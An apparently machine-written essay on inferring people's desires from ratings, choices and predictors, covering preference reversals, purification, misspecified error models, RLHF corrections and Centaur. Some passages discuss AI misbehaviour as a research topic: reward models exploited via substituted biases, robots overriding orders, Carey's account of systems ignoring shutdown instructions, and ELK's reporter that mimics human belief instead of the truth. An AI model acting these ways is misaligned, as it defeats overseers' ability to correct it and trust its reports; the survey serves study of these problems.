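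Learning the errors had a drawback, because the networks planned only approximately. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planning formula that assumed no mistakes. For the simulated person who made none, it earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. It also did better for the five types with a systematic bias but no random mistakes, perhaps because most of them still reached the best square. Random mistakes usually lowered its score sharply, to 8.7% for two types. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers will need a middle ground between learning errors from data and building in what psychologists already know.

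For surveys, the equivalent would be to have people rate things whose value to them the researcher already knows, such as the outcomes in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery game. This method assumes that people make the same errors in the game as in the survey. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption very strong, since people may have different biases in different tasks. Benjamin and colleagues' respondents carried only part of their rating habits from one topic to another. Researchers must also assume that participants want the game's points, but that is easier to accept than most normative assumptions, particularly if they pay participants for the points.

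### Is there always a desire to find?

All these replies assume that a settled desire exists before anyone asks about it. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, questions this with a story about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. An intermediate model is like the first umpire because it treats desires as real but imperfectly reported. Slovic thinks the evidence favors the third, since people often construct a preference while answering, and the kind of question affects what they construct.

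Much of that evidence comes from preference reversals like those in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets. In 1973, the two researchers found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one.

In a later study, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) compared the bets with fixed sums of money to find the source of such reversals. Nearly two thirds came from "overpricing" the riskier bet, which means that people priced it higher than a sum they preferred to it. Slovic warns that "overpricing" describes only the direction of the mismatch between prices and choices, and doesn't imply that the choices were right and the prices wrong.

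An intermediate model with one desire for each bet and separate response processes for choosing and pricing could fit these data well. It would yield a value for each desire, but the good fit would not show that the gamblers had any such value in mind before they answered.

Reversals also affect questions about things people rarely buy or sell. Irwin and colleagues (1993) asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer, and 41% chose the cleaner air but gave the computer a higher cash value. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) concluded that designers of environmental surveys should focus less on uncovering a value people already hold and more on helping them build one they can defend.

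### Purified preferences

Economists have had a similar debate about *preference purification*, the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and using the result to judge what is good for that person.

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) give the example of a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but not quite consistently. Bleichrodt et al. propose what is in effect an intermediate model. They would fit the answers with a model in which people misjudge probabilities and give losses extra weight, then remove both distortions and choose the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

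Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that the approach models a person as a perfectly rational agent, with no psychology of its own, trapped inside a psychological shell. In an experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at only $3.12. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

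Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has perfect intelligence, memory and self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary customer called Joe. Joe is more likely to take cream cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner wouldn't necessarily be immune to this, because better reasoning would help him calculate and remember but wouldn't determine how much he wants cake. They conclude that when context affects a choice, there may be no error of reasoning to remove.

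Defenders of purification deny that it requires an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. On this view, a purified preference can be a standard that economists apply to someone's attitudes from outside. But there may be several ways to make conflicting attitudes consistent. A person would be consistent if they valued the mug at $3.12 in every context, or at $7.12 in every context.

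The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid having to pick one. Their approach, as Infante and colleagues describe it, separates the objects a person chooses between from *ancillary conditions*, which may affect the choice but which the analyst considers irrelevant, such as where a dish stands on a counter. The analyst accepts a preference for one object over another if it holds under all such conditions, and makes no judgement if it changes with them. Suppose one student valued the mug at $7.12 when selling and $3.12 when choosing. The analyst could say that the student prefers the mug to $2 and prefers $10 to the mug, but could not compare the mug with $5.

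Bernheim and Rangel would narrow such gaps by discarding choices that people made when they couldn't attend to the information or process it properly. Infante and colleagues consider the method rather unhelpful without this step. The analyst still has to decide which conditions are irrelevant and which choices to discard. Both decisions require normative assumptions, though the method needs fewer of them than full purification because it can leave a question open.

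Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that every gap in a person's preferences should eventually be filled. In their account, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs the results against one another where possible, and finally acts. The weighing may not produce an answer. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a secure country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. A model that gives every outcome a single number can't represent this. They suggest alternatives such as a range of values for each outcome or a separate score for each standard, but acknowledge that more flexible descriptions tend to be harder to work with.

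### Some questions have more settled answers than others

People may still have stable desires about some things. Infante and colleagues accept that a household which wants a fixed amount of electricity would rather pay less for it. If it picks a more expensive tariff because the pricing is complicated, it is reasonable to call that a mistake. Slovic applies the theory of constructed preferences mainly to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a career or a surgical treatment. Two research teams eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets, where participants faced the same kind of decision repeatedly, got feedback and were penalised heavily for inconsistency. Experience may have helped the participants find out what they wanted, or they may have learned from the penalties to be consistent about something they had no firm view on.

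The questions that AI developers ask vary in the same way. Someone who asks a chatbot for a program almost certainly wants one that runs, however the developer phrases the question. They are less likely to have a settled view on how much warmer the reply should be, just as with the price of the mug. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise separated genuine preferences from those that annotators construct on the spot. People can also have a settled view on only part of a question. Nearly everyone would rather break a leg than lose a close friend, but many people may never have had a view on whether the loss is 50 or 500 times as bad.

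Developers can look for the settled parts of a person's desires by measuring them in several ways, preferably ones prone to different errors. If ratings, choices between gambles and later behaviour all imply a similar value, a desire the person already had explains the agreement better than a coincidence between three separate habits. Agreement can't rule out the reversed planner, but a modest normative assumption can. If the methods disagree and no known habit explains the difference, the model should give a range of values, as Bernheim and Rangel would for the mug, because a single figure would be more precise than the person's desires are.

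## What happens when the model of human error is wrong?

An intermediate model corrects people's answers using an assumption about how they make mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the correction can replace one error with another. The new error can be large, as in the example of the woman who rated outcome B at 40 and C at 100.

### Two theories of the same gambles

She preferred a 2% chance of C to B for certain, but not a 0.5% chance. The earlier estimate of what C is worth to her assumed that she weighs those chances accurately, but people often give small chances too much weight. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight w that people give to a probability p of winning something:

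w = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices that γ is about 0.61 for gains. With that value, the same two choices have a different meaning:

| | She weighs chances accurately | She overweights small chances |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a 2% chance | 2% | 8.1% |
| Weight of a 0.5% chance | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Value of C compared with B | 50 to 200 times | 12 to 27 times |
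| Value of D compared with B | 7 to 14 times | 3.5 to 5 times |

In the last row, as before, we assume that her response curve is logarithmic and that she rated D at 70, halfway between B and C. The ranges do not overlap, so a researcher with the wrong theory would be confident in a wrong answer.

Asking her about more gambles between B and C would not settle which theory is right. Suppose she finds a 1% chance of C exactly as good as getting B for certain. Then C is worth 100 times as much as B if she weighs chances accurately and 18 times as much if she doesn't, and both theories fit her answer perfectly.

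A chain of gambles could settle whether she weighs chances accurately. Suppose she overweights small chances, C is worth 18 times as much as B, and D is worth 4.2 times as much as B. She would find B as good as a 16% chance of D, and D as good as a 16% chance of C. A researcher who assumed she weighed chances accurately would infer a ratio of about 6.2 for each step, and so a ratio of 38 between C and B. But the direct gamble between B and C implied a ratio of 100, so the assumption must be wrong. With real people, the researcher would need many answers to tell such a contradiction from random mistakes.

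### Does a nearly correct model give nearly correct desires?

Nobody has a perfect theory of human choice, so it matters how much a small error in the theory can distort the values inferred from it. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied programs that infer a person's values by finding those that make the person's actions most probable under an assumed model of behaviour. They prove that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, one can always construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation but whose values the program gets very wrong.

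The proof tailors the invented person to the data. A few exact angles are a negligible share of the infinitely many possible ones, so changing how likely the person is to choose them hardly affects how well the model fits overall. But the program infers preferences from those angles alone. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because that person would have to favor one precise angle and almost never choose the angles right next to it.

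Their second theorem is more encouraging. Under two conditions,

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch between model and behaviour

The mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the model gives every action the right probability. Halving the mismatch halves the upper limit on the squared error.

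The first condition is that the data single out one best set of values, which ratings and choices often fail to do. The second is that the logarithm of an action's probability, graphed against the candidate values, has a single peak and curves downward everywhere by at least an amount c. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to pick vanilla again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this natural-sounding condition.

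A compressed rating scale makes c small or breaks the second condition. If the woman's ratings follow 10 + 30·log₁₀(value), an error of one rating point in the assumed curve changes an inferred value by about 8%. For outcome A, which is worth 1, that is 0.08 units, but for C, which is worth 1,000, it is 80 units.

Hong and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated people in small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Some of these people underestimated how often they would slip, some were short-sighted, some misjudged the engines and some were still learning. In each case, a small mismatch caused only a small error in the inferred values.

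They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then mixed increasing amounts of it into a model of near-perfect play. As they did so, the inferred location of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This is a fairly easy test, because each step moved the model towards the behaviour it was meant to describe. Psychologists trying to improve a theory can't be sure that their changes move it in the right direction.

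### Overestimating how reliable people are

Noisy rationality has one setting, the reliability α, which developers often leave at 1 without checking. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that setting α too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose someone slips and picks an option worth one unit less to them than the alternative, and a program is weighing whether they value that option one unit more or one unit less. The slip multiplies the odds of the wrong answer, one unit more, by 2.7 if α is 1 and by 148 if α is 5. A program that assumes too much reliability therefore draws strong conclusions from slips. If α is too low and the person never slips, the true values still fit the data as well as any others, and the program is only less sure of them than it could be.

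Ghosal and colleagues first estimated α for simulated people from a few tasks with known goals. When feedback was very noisy, using this estimate worked much better than assuming α was 1, and almost as well as knowing the true value. The estimate also helped with people who were short-sighted or who judged an experience by its most intense moment, although a correct model of the bias often did much better. It did not help with people who overestimated the chances of good outcomes. Changing α would not fix the problem with the woman's gambles either, because overweighting small chances shifts her choices in one direction, and α describes only how much they scatter.

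In one study, seven people either steered through a slippery grid, which was hard, or compared two routes, which was easy. Estimating α separately for each task improved what the program learned from the steering and did not worsen what it learned from the comparisons. This suggests that developers who combine ratings, choices and corrections should not assume people are equally reliable at all of them.

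### A wrong model that does little harm

Developers sometimes get good results from a model that describes people badly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two models of how people judge short clips of a vehicle. The usual model assumes that people judge a clip by the points the vehicle earns. The other assumes that they judge it by *regret*, which measures how far the driver's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose one car is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet, while another scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. The first car has lost fewer points, but the second scores lower on regret.

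The regret rule predicted 1,812 choices by 50 people in the delivery game better than the points rule did, but neither predicted them well. Their scores are equivalent to assigning each actual choice a probability of about 57% under regret and 54% under points, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then asked what happens if people choose by regret but developers assume people add up points. The developers' program learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, so the best action in any situation scores zero and all others score less. If the program learns these scores exactly, a robot that maximizes their total still takes the best action every time, despite the developers' mistake.

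In practice, one error that matters a lot is adding the wrong number to the points for every step. When two clips are equally long, adding the same number to every step does not change which clip has the higher total, so developers can't work out the right number from people's choices. If it is too high, the robot may drive in circles forever to earn points and never finish the task. If it is too low, the robot may end a task it should have continued. Developers can reduce the problem by adding steps worth zero after the end of each task. In 1,080 simulated runs, misreading regret as points changed performance in only 75. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the standard assumption works so well despite its poor fit, but they warn developers against relying on it.

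This mistake is mostly harmless because it doesn't change the best action in any situation. A wrong theory of the woman's gambles, however, changes how much C is worth relative to B, and so which risks an AI should take for her.

When developers can't tell which assumption is true, they can ask which would do less harm if it were false. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare two assumptions about a person a robot is watching. A literal person pursues what they want, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the robot what they want. Milli and Dragan prove that assuming people are literal is more robust to being wrong. A robot programmed to assume that someone is teaching it, when they aren't, will interpret things the person did for no particular reason as messages.

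### Correcting one bias at a time in language models

Developers of language models often correct one known bias and leave others uncorrected. For example, annotators tend to favor long responses, so developers may penalize length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, applied such a penalty while training a small Llama model. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. When they trained it without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

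Lamparth and colleagues explain that a reward model has many flaws, and that a system which can no longer exploit one will exploit another. They tested only one language model with one reward model in this experiment, and some of the lost accuracy may simply come from having fewer words. They also prove a more general result about how corrections are tested. Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses, but no score on such a test is enough to determine whether the correction worked, moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the testers know the true value of every response. Training can lead the model to write kinds of responses that are rare in the test set. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked. They recommend measuring what a system produces after training on the corrected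 scores, including its length, confidence, flattery and accuracy.

A wrong assumption about random mistakes can also change what a language model learns. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) examines direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. In one constructed example with several types of users, making their choices noisier reversed which of two answers DPO favored, even though the users' desires hadn't changed. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers can't separate anonymous users into groups and estimate each group's values when each user contributes as little as one choice.

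*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that partially protects against a wrong model of human error. The method uses both a model of people's choices and a reference policy, which is the language model that training starts from. With enough data, it gives the right result if either one is correct. It therefore depends less on the Bradley-Terry formula, but it still learns any bias that all annotators share.

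A model of human error that is correct at first may become wrong later. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that models of human feedback need to vary with the person and the situation, and change over time as people learn or get tired. A correction that developers estimate from an annotator's first hour of work may be wrong by the fifth hour.

### When the person stands by the answer

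Suppose that the woman does overweight small chances and that C is worth 18 times as much to her as B. An AI offers to choose for her between B for certain and a 3% chance of C. By expected value, the gamble is worth about half as much as B, so the AI would pick B. But she treats a 3% chance as if it were about 10%, so she wants the gamble, even after the AI explains the odds. Should the AI follow its model or her choice?

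People make mistakes they would rather not make, so there is a case for correcting them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever seems best. If its model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better if it ever has reason to disobey. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can gain over always obeying in the long run, but the more slowly it learns what the person wants.

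Taking people's answers at face value also assumes that their response curves are straight. The restaurant-goer can stand by both her ratings and still reject what their sum implies. So asking whether she would give up the dinner for two sandwiches is better than asking whether she really meant four stars.

The paternalism objection is that people have the right to run their own lives, even badly. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that someone's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to act differently. But he allowed an exception for a person about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they do not want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, the bystander should only warn them and let them decide.

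Mill's distinction suggests that correcting a false belief about what happened, such as thinking the robot hand had grasped a ball, is easier to defend than overruling a taste for risk. The woman knows the odds. She may be misjudging them, but she may also enjoy hoping for C, which a model that counts only expected value would treat as an error.

Milli and colleagues found that the robot's advantage over one that always obeys depends on a correct model. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and may do worse than the obedient one. Suppose a chatbot's model assumes that people either always prefer longer replies or always prefer shorter ones. A user who could ask for one, two or three paragraphs asks for two. No preference that the model allows makes two the best choice, so the chatbot would treat this sensible request as a mistake every time.

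Including irrelevant features has the opposite effect, making the robot obey more than it needs to, though it still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a richer model and towards obedience. They also suggest checking how the robot responds to a person's first order. A robot that acts on the best-fitting values should almost always follow that order, so if it would refuse, its model is probably missing something and it should obey.

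Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that the same weakness can affect instructions to shut down. A system that learns values has a reason to follow such an instruction only if it treats it as information about what is valuable, and a programming error can remove that reason. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on something simpler, such as one small part of the system that developers have verified. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that researchers disagree about whether such systems' tendency to defer to people only while uncertain is an advantage or a flaw.

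### Safeguards against a wrong correction

One safeguard is to keep the uncertainty wide enough to include every plausible theory. If the researcher can't tell how the woman weighs chances, C could be worth anywhere from 12 to 200 times as much as B. By expected value, she should take any chance of C above about 8% and refuse any chance below 0.5%, whichever theory is right. For chances in between, including the 3% gamble, the better choice depends on which theory is right, and the AI should leave the choice to her.

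Another is to let objections count as evidence. Suppose the modeller thinks there is an 80% chance that an answer is an error. After hearing an explanation, 90% of people who really meant their answer stand by it, as do 30% of those who had made an error. If this person stands by the answer, the probability of an error falls to 57%:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.57

If the modeller instead assumes that mistaken people are as stubborn as everyone else, the probability stays at 80% whatever the person says. Nobody could then correct the model by objecting, so developers should measure these rates rather than assume them.

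People can object to a correction to their answers only if they see it, but seeing it may also influence them. In their driving study, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a car driving well and another a video of a car crashing. The group that saw the crash chose cautious driving more often than the other group, though the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The researchers distinguish honest calibration from manipulation by whether the examples represent how the system behaves. A developer could likewise show people typical consequences of a correction instead of the most persuasive ones.

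Because of choice blindness, people may also accept a correction that is wrong. Developers could check for this by showing a few people a correction in the wrong direction and telling them afterwards that it was wrong. If people accept it as often as the real one, their agreement is weak evidence that the real correction is right.

These safeguards are easier to apply in an app that serves one person than in RLHF, where developers pool answers from many annotators, who usually don't see what the reward model has inferred. Developers could send a sample of corrected rankings to the annotators who gave the original answers, especially where the correction reverses a choice, and include their replies in the next round of fitting.

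## When does a model of people become too indirect to contain their desires?

A developer who distrusts every theory of human error might train a general predictor instead of choosing one. The predictor might forecast people's ratings, gambles and objections better than any intermediate model. But the commenter who asked for exactly one more level of indirection warned that it might be impossible to identify people's desires within such a predictor.

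### Where desires appear

Steiner's argument for this warning begins with the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting people from their beliefs and desires rather than from the particles they are made of. *The AI is the model* gives the example of wanting to go to the gym. A list of the positions of someone's atoms includes neither a gym nor a wish to go there, and we can't learn what one member wants from gym attendance figures for a whole city. Desires belong to a level of description between these two.

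The next premise is that training favors whatever description forecasts best, because developers judge a general predictor only by its forecasts. Steiner expects that, with enough data and computing power, this description will be more detailed than the one people use. For example, a model that tracked the restaurant-goer's blood sugar, sleep and thumb movements might forecast her star ratings better than one that estimated how much she liked the food. If so, a predictor can keep improving without ever having a part that represents her desires.

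Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about what goes wrong when an AI pursues an imperfect measure of human values, describes the extreme case. Suppose the best predictor simulates a person particle by particle. We could still divide it into a "model of the person" and the person's "values" by calling the physical description the model and the laws of physics the values. This division would fit every action perfectly. But everything that happens obeys the laws of physics, so an AI that served these values would find all futures equally good, including one in which the person starved.

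To infer what people want, an AI needs an everyday model of the whole situation as well as of the person. Steiner explains in *The artificial intentional stance* why it isn't enough to add a rule that humans are special objects with desires and let the AI model everything else as it likes. If someone wants to eat a strawberry, "eat" and "strawberry" belong to the same everyday description as "want", and a chemical model of the fruit may have no category that matches what the person has in mind.

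The premise about training is the easiest to doubt. No developer can simulate a person particle by particle, and a model with limited capacity has to store information compactly. Suppose it must forecast five kinds of answer, such as ratings, prices and choices between gambles, for each of 1,000 outcomes. It could store 5,000 separate numbers, or 1,000 desires and a few numbers for each kind of answer. Language models also learn from text in which people often explain what others do by what they want.

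Steiner doubts that efficiency alone would lead a model to learn our concept of desire, because there may be many efficient ways to model people, and the psychological theories people use have changed over history. This shows that training need not produce that concept. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does in practice.

### Would better generalisation be enough?

A reader of *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* thought Steiner was too confident. The reader pointed out that travellers learn what foreigners value even though brains differ in how they encode the world. Similarly, an AI that understood people at a lower level might express their values perfectly well in its own terms. If the worry was that the AI would generalise badly to new situations, the reader argued, everyone in machine learning was already working on that problem, and any advanced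 AI would need a solution.

Steiner answered with the example of health. Someone who wants to stay healthy and someone who wants their organs to stay as they are will make the same choices today. If technology allowed people to replace their organs with machines, the first might accept and the second refuse. The AI therefore needs information beyond today's choices to tell which of the two a person wants.

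Steiner then distinguished three tasks that are all called generalisation. The simplest is to predict more answers like those in the training data. The second, which is harder, is to predict answers in unfamiliar situations, as when a program that has learned to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary has to convert 33. The third is to produce better answers than the people who supplied the examples, as when a program learns a video game from human players and then beats them. This third task often requires a model of the player, and at the time programmers mostly wrote such models by hand.

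Correcting a compressed rating scale is similar to the video game example. A program that perfectly predicted answers it had not seen would predict that the restaurant-goer will give four stars to a sandwich shop that has not opened yet. It would have learned her rating habit, but nothing in its training would indicate that the habit should be removed.

The reader also suggested that the AI could list every reasonable generalisation of people's answers, construct cases in which these disagree, and ask people about those cases until few generalisations remained. Steiner objected that the cases where the generalisations disagree most may also be the ones that people judge worst. People may answer them confidently but carelessly, or say whatever preserves their self-image, and the AI would treat those answers as strong evidence.

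Both are partly right about surveys. Offering the woman gambles after she has rated outcomes B and C is a form of active questioning, and it reveals what more rating questions could not. But the AI already needs some model of how people answer to know which new question will help, so Steiner wants it to treat preferences as objects inside a model of the person.

### Agent-shaped models

Steiner proposes looking for desires only in *agent-shaped* models, which describe a person as wanting things and acting on those wants within human limits. Of these, Steiner favors the ones that explain a lot for their size. One possible score is the number of bits a model saves in predicting behaviour, minus the number it takes to describe the model. A preference for two bananas over one scores well if it predicts what someone does across many situations. If the person's answer depends on how the question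 is worded or which argument they read first, the preference explains little, whatever the person says about it.

The model does not have to cover everything. Steiner compares desires to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature and works well under ordinary conditions, though nobody considers it fundamental. People can also have desires that are never met. Someone who has only ever received one banana at a time may still prefer two, if that preference helps explain how they react to getting one.

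Scale compression is a useful test of the proposal. The woman's two choices between gambles had a probability of about 5% if we assume she uses the rating scale evenly, and 78% if we assume she compresses it. Each doubling of the probability saves one bit, so assuming compression saves almost 4 bits.

Suppose it takes 20 extra bits to describe the bend in her response curve. Two choices by one woman would not save enough bits to justify including it. But if 1,000 people share the bend and face similar gambles, including it saves nearly 4,000 bits and still takes only 20 to describe. The method is therefore good at finding the distortion that comparisons between raters miss, as long as the data include something besides ratings. With ratings alone, the bend would save nothing, and the method would select the even scale because it is simpler.

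The score does little to exclude a model with her desires reversed, because reversing them hardly lengthens the model. The restriction to human-like agents has to exclude it, and that restriction is a normative assumption.

If several agent-shaped models score almost equally well, Steiner would compare them. For example, one theory of the woman's gambles puts the value of C at 50 to 200 times that of B, and the other puts it at 12 to 27 times. Both ranges are far above the 2.5 that her ratings imply, so the developer can be fairly sure that she compresses the scale. The amount of compression differs between the theories, so Steiner would distrust any plan that depended on the exact amount. The comparison helps only if the models differ in the relevant assumptions. Ten models that all assumed an even scale would all give 2.5, but that would not be evidence that the figure is right.

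Steiner denies that there is one true model of a person. If one of the models were true and the developer didn't know which, it would make sense to average their ratings. In Steiner's example of where averaging can lead, a meal gets 2 out of 10 from nine models of your tastes and 1,000 out of 10 from a tenth. The average is about 102, so the meal would rank above a dinner that gets an 8 from all ten. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models or subtract something for disagreement.

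When people compress their ratings, this caution can make an AI reject a valuable option. If C is really worth 100 Bs, a 3% chance of it is worth three Bs. On the most pessimistic estimate in the example, the same chance is worth about a third of a B, so a cautious AI would turn it down. A reader of *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in Steiner's series, raised a related concern that every available option may be unfamiliar when AI systems are inventing new technologies. Steiner's list of unsolved problems includes how to find agent-shaped models inside a large model of the world, and how to compare preferences between models that divide up the world differently.

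### Centaur

The best-known general predictor of human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, into a text dataset called Psych-101. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far.

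The table shows the average error in predicting choices, measured by negative log-likelihood (lower is better). The specialised models are psychologists' theories of particular tasks.

| Choices to predict | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story around it | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
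| A familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

For new participants, Centaur's score is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur predicted people better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

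Critics have questioned how Centaur predicts human choices better than specialised models do. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage came from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on four tasks after replacing the instructions with one to always answer "J". A model that followed instructions would have answered "J" every time. Centaur still predicted human choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, though less accurately than with the real instructions.

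A larger study partly addresses this criticism. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data and removed information from the prompts of 27 experiments. Deleting the instructions reduced accuracy only slightly. Replacing what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points" made the predictions worse than chance, so past choices alone could not explain the models' success. Some of this drop may have occurred because the altered prompts resembled nothing in the training data.

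Other critics doubt that Centaur resembles a mind. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints in a *Science* news article that it recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman speed. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that it lacks the basic limits of human cognition and that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Oh and Gobet accept that such models explain nothing about how people make choices, but would use them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much of that a theory has missed.

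A model can lack human limits and still represent what people want, so none of this settles whether Centaur contains desires. A better reason for doubt is that its training data, Psych-101, does not link the same person's behaviour across experiments. Training therefore never rewarded Centaur for representing what a person wants in a way that carries over from one task to another. In many of the tasks, the experimenters also supplied the goal, which was to earn points. Success on those tasks is little evidence that the model could discover a goal nobody had specified.

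A general predictor can still help researchers build an intermediate model. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing four experts' verdicts on each. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible rule behind the choices. Under this rule, people choose the product with more positive verdicts and follow the most reliable expert only when there is a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that the rule got wrong, where people sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the new model scored 71.7, against 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the strict rule.

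The resulting formula is short enough to read, and it describes a response process in which people combine expert opinions. It doesn't show that participants wanted the better product. The researchers could assume they did, but they couldn't make a similar assumption about what people want if they were asking how warm a chatbot's replies should be.

### Answers that imitate people

Even if a large predictor represents what people want somewhere in its activations, developers would still have to get that information out. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines this problem for facts instead of desires. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. Developers add a *reporter*, which reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it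 on cases where people know the answer.

Two kinds of reporter would perform perfectly in training. A *direct translator* finds the part of the internal state that represents the diamond and uses it to report whether the diamond is there. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the cameras would say and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to favor the direct translator, such as rewarding simpler reporters, and for each they describe circumstances in which training could still favor the human simulator.

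For desires, the human simulator is a program that predicts what a person would report. Its answer to how much the restaurant-goer wants the dinner would be "five stars", the same as hers. Developers who trained a reporter on her ratings would reward the human simulator for every answer, including the distorted ones. With the diamond, they could at least open the vault in some cases to check whether the answer was right.

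The closest equivalent is a task where the researcher sets the goal, such as the delivery game with known points. If participants compressed the scale when rating outcomes worth $1, $10 and $1,000 to them, a human simulator would repeat the compressed ratings and fail the check, while a direct translator would give the dollar amounts. Developers would then have to hope that a reporter that passed the check with money would also be accurate about outcomes such as dinners and broken legs.

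Steiner thinks good translation raises many of the same problems as learning values, because it requires knowing how people want things explained to them. The subject matter also differs, since a person may have no settled desire until somebody asks, whereas the diamond is either in the vault or not.

### Tests for a desire variable

A developer who finds a variable in a model that might represent a desire can test whether it behaves like one. The woman in the earlier example values B at 10, D at 100 and C at 1,000, but rates them 40, 70 and 100. For simplicity, we assume she weighs chances accurately. The table compares a variable that represents the value of D to her with one that stores the rating she would give it.

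| Change | Variable for her desire | Variable for her rating |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the scale upside down, so that 0 is best and 100 is worst | Stays at 100 | Moves from 70 to 30 |
| Offer her a chance of D in place of B for certain | Predicts that she accepts any chance above 10% | Predicts that she accepts any chance above 57% |
| Multiply the variable for D by ten inside the model | Predicted rating rises to 100, and she now accepts any chance above 1% | Predicted rating changes, but predicted gambles need not |

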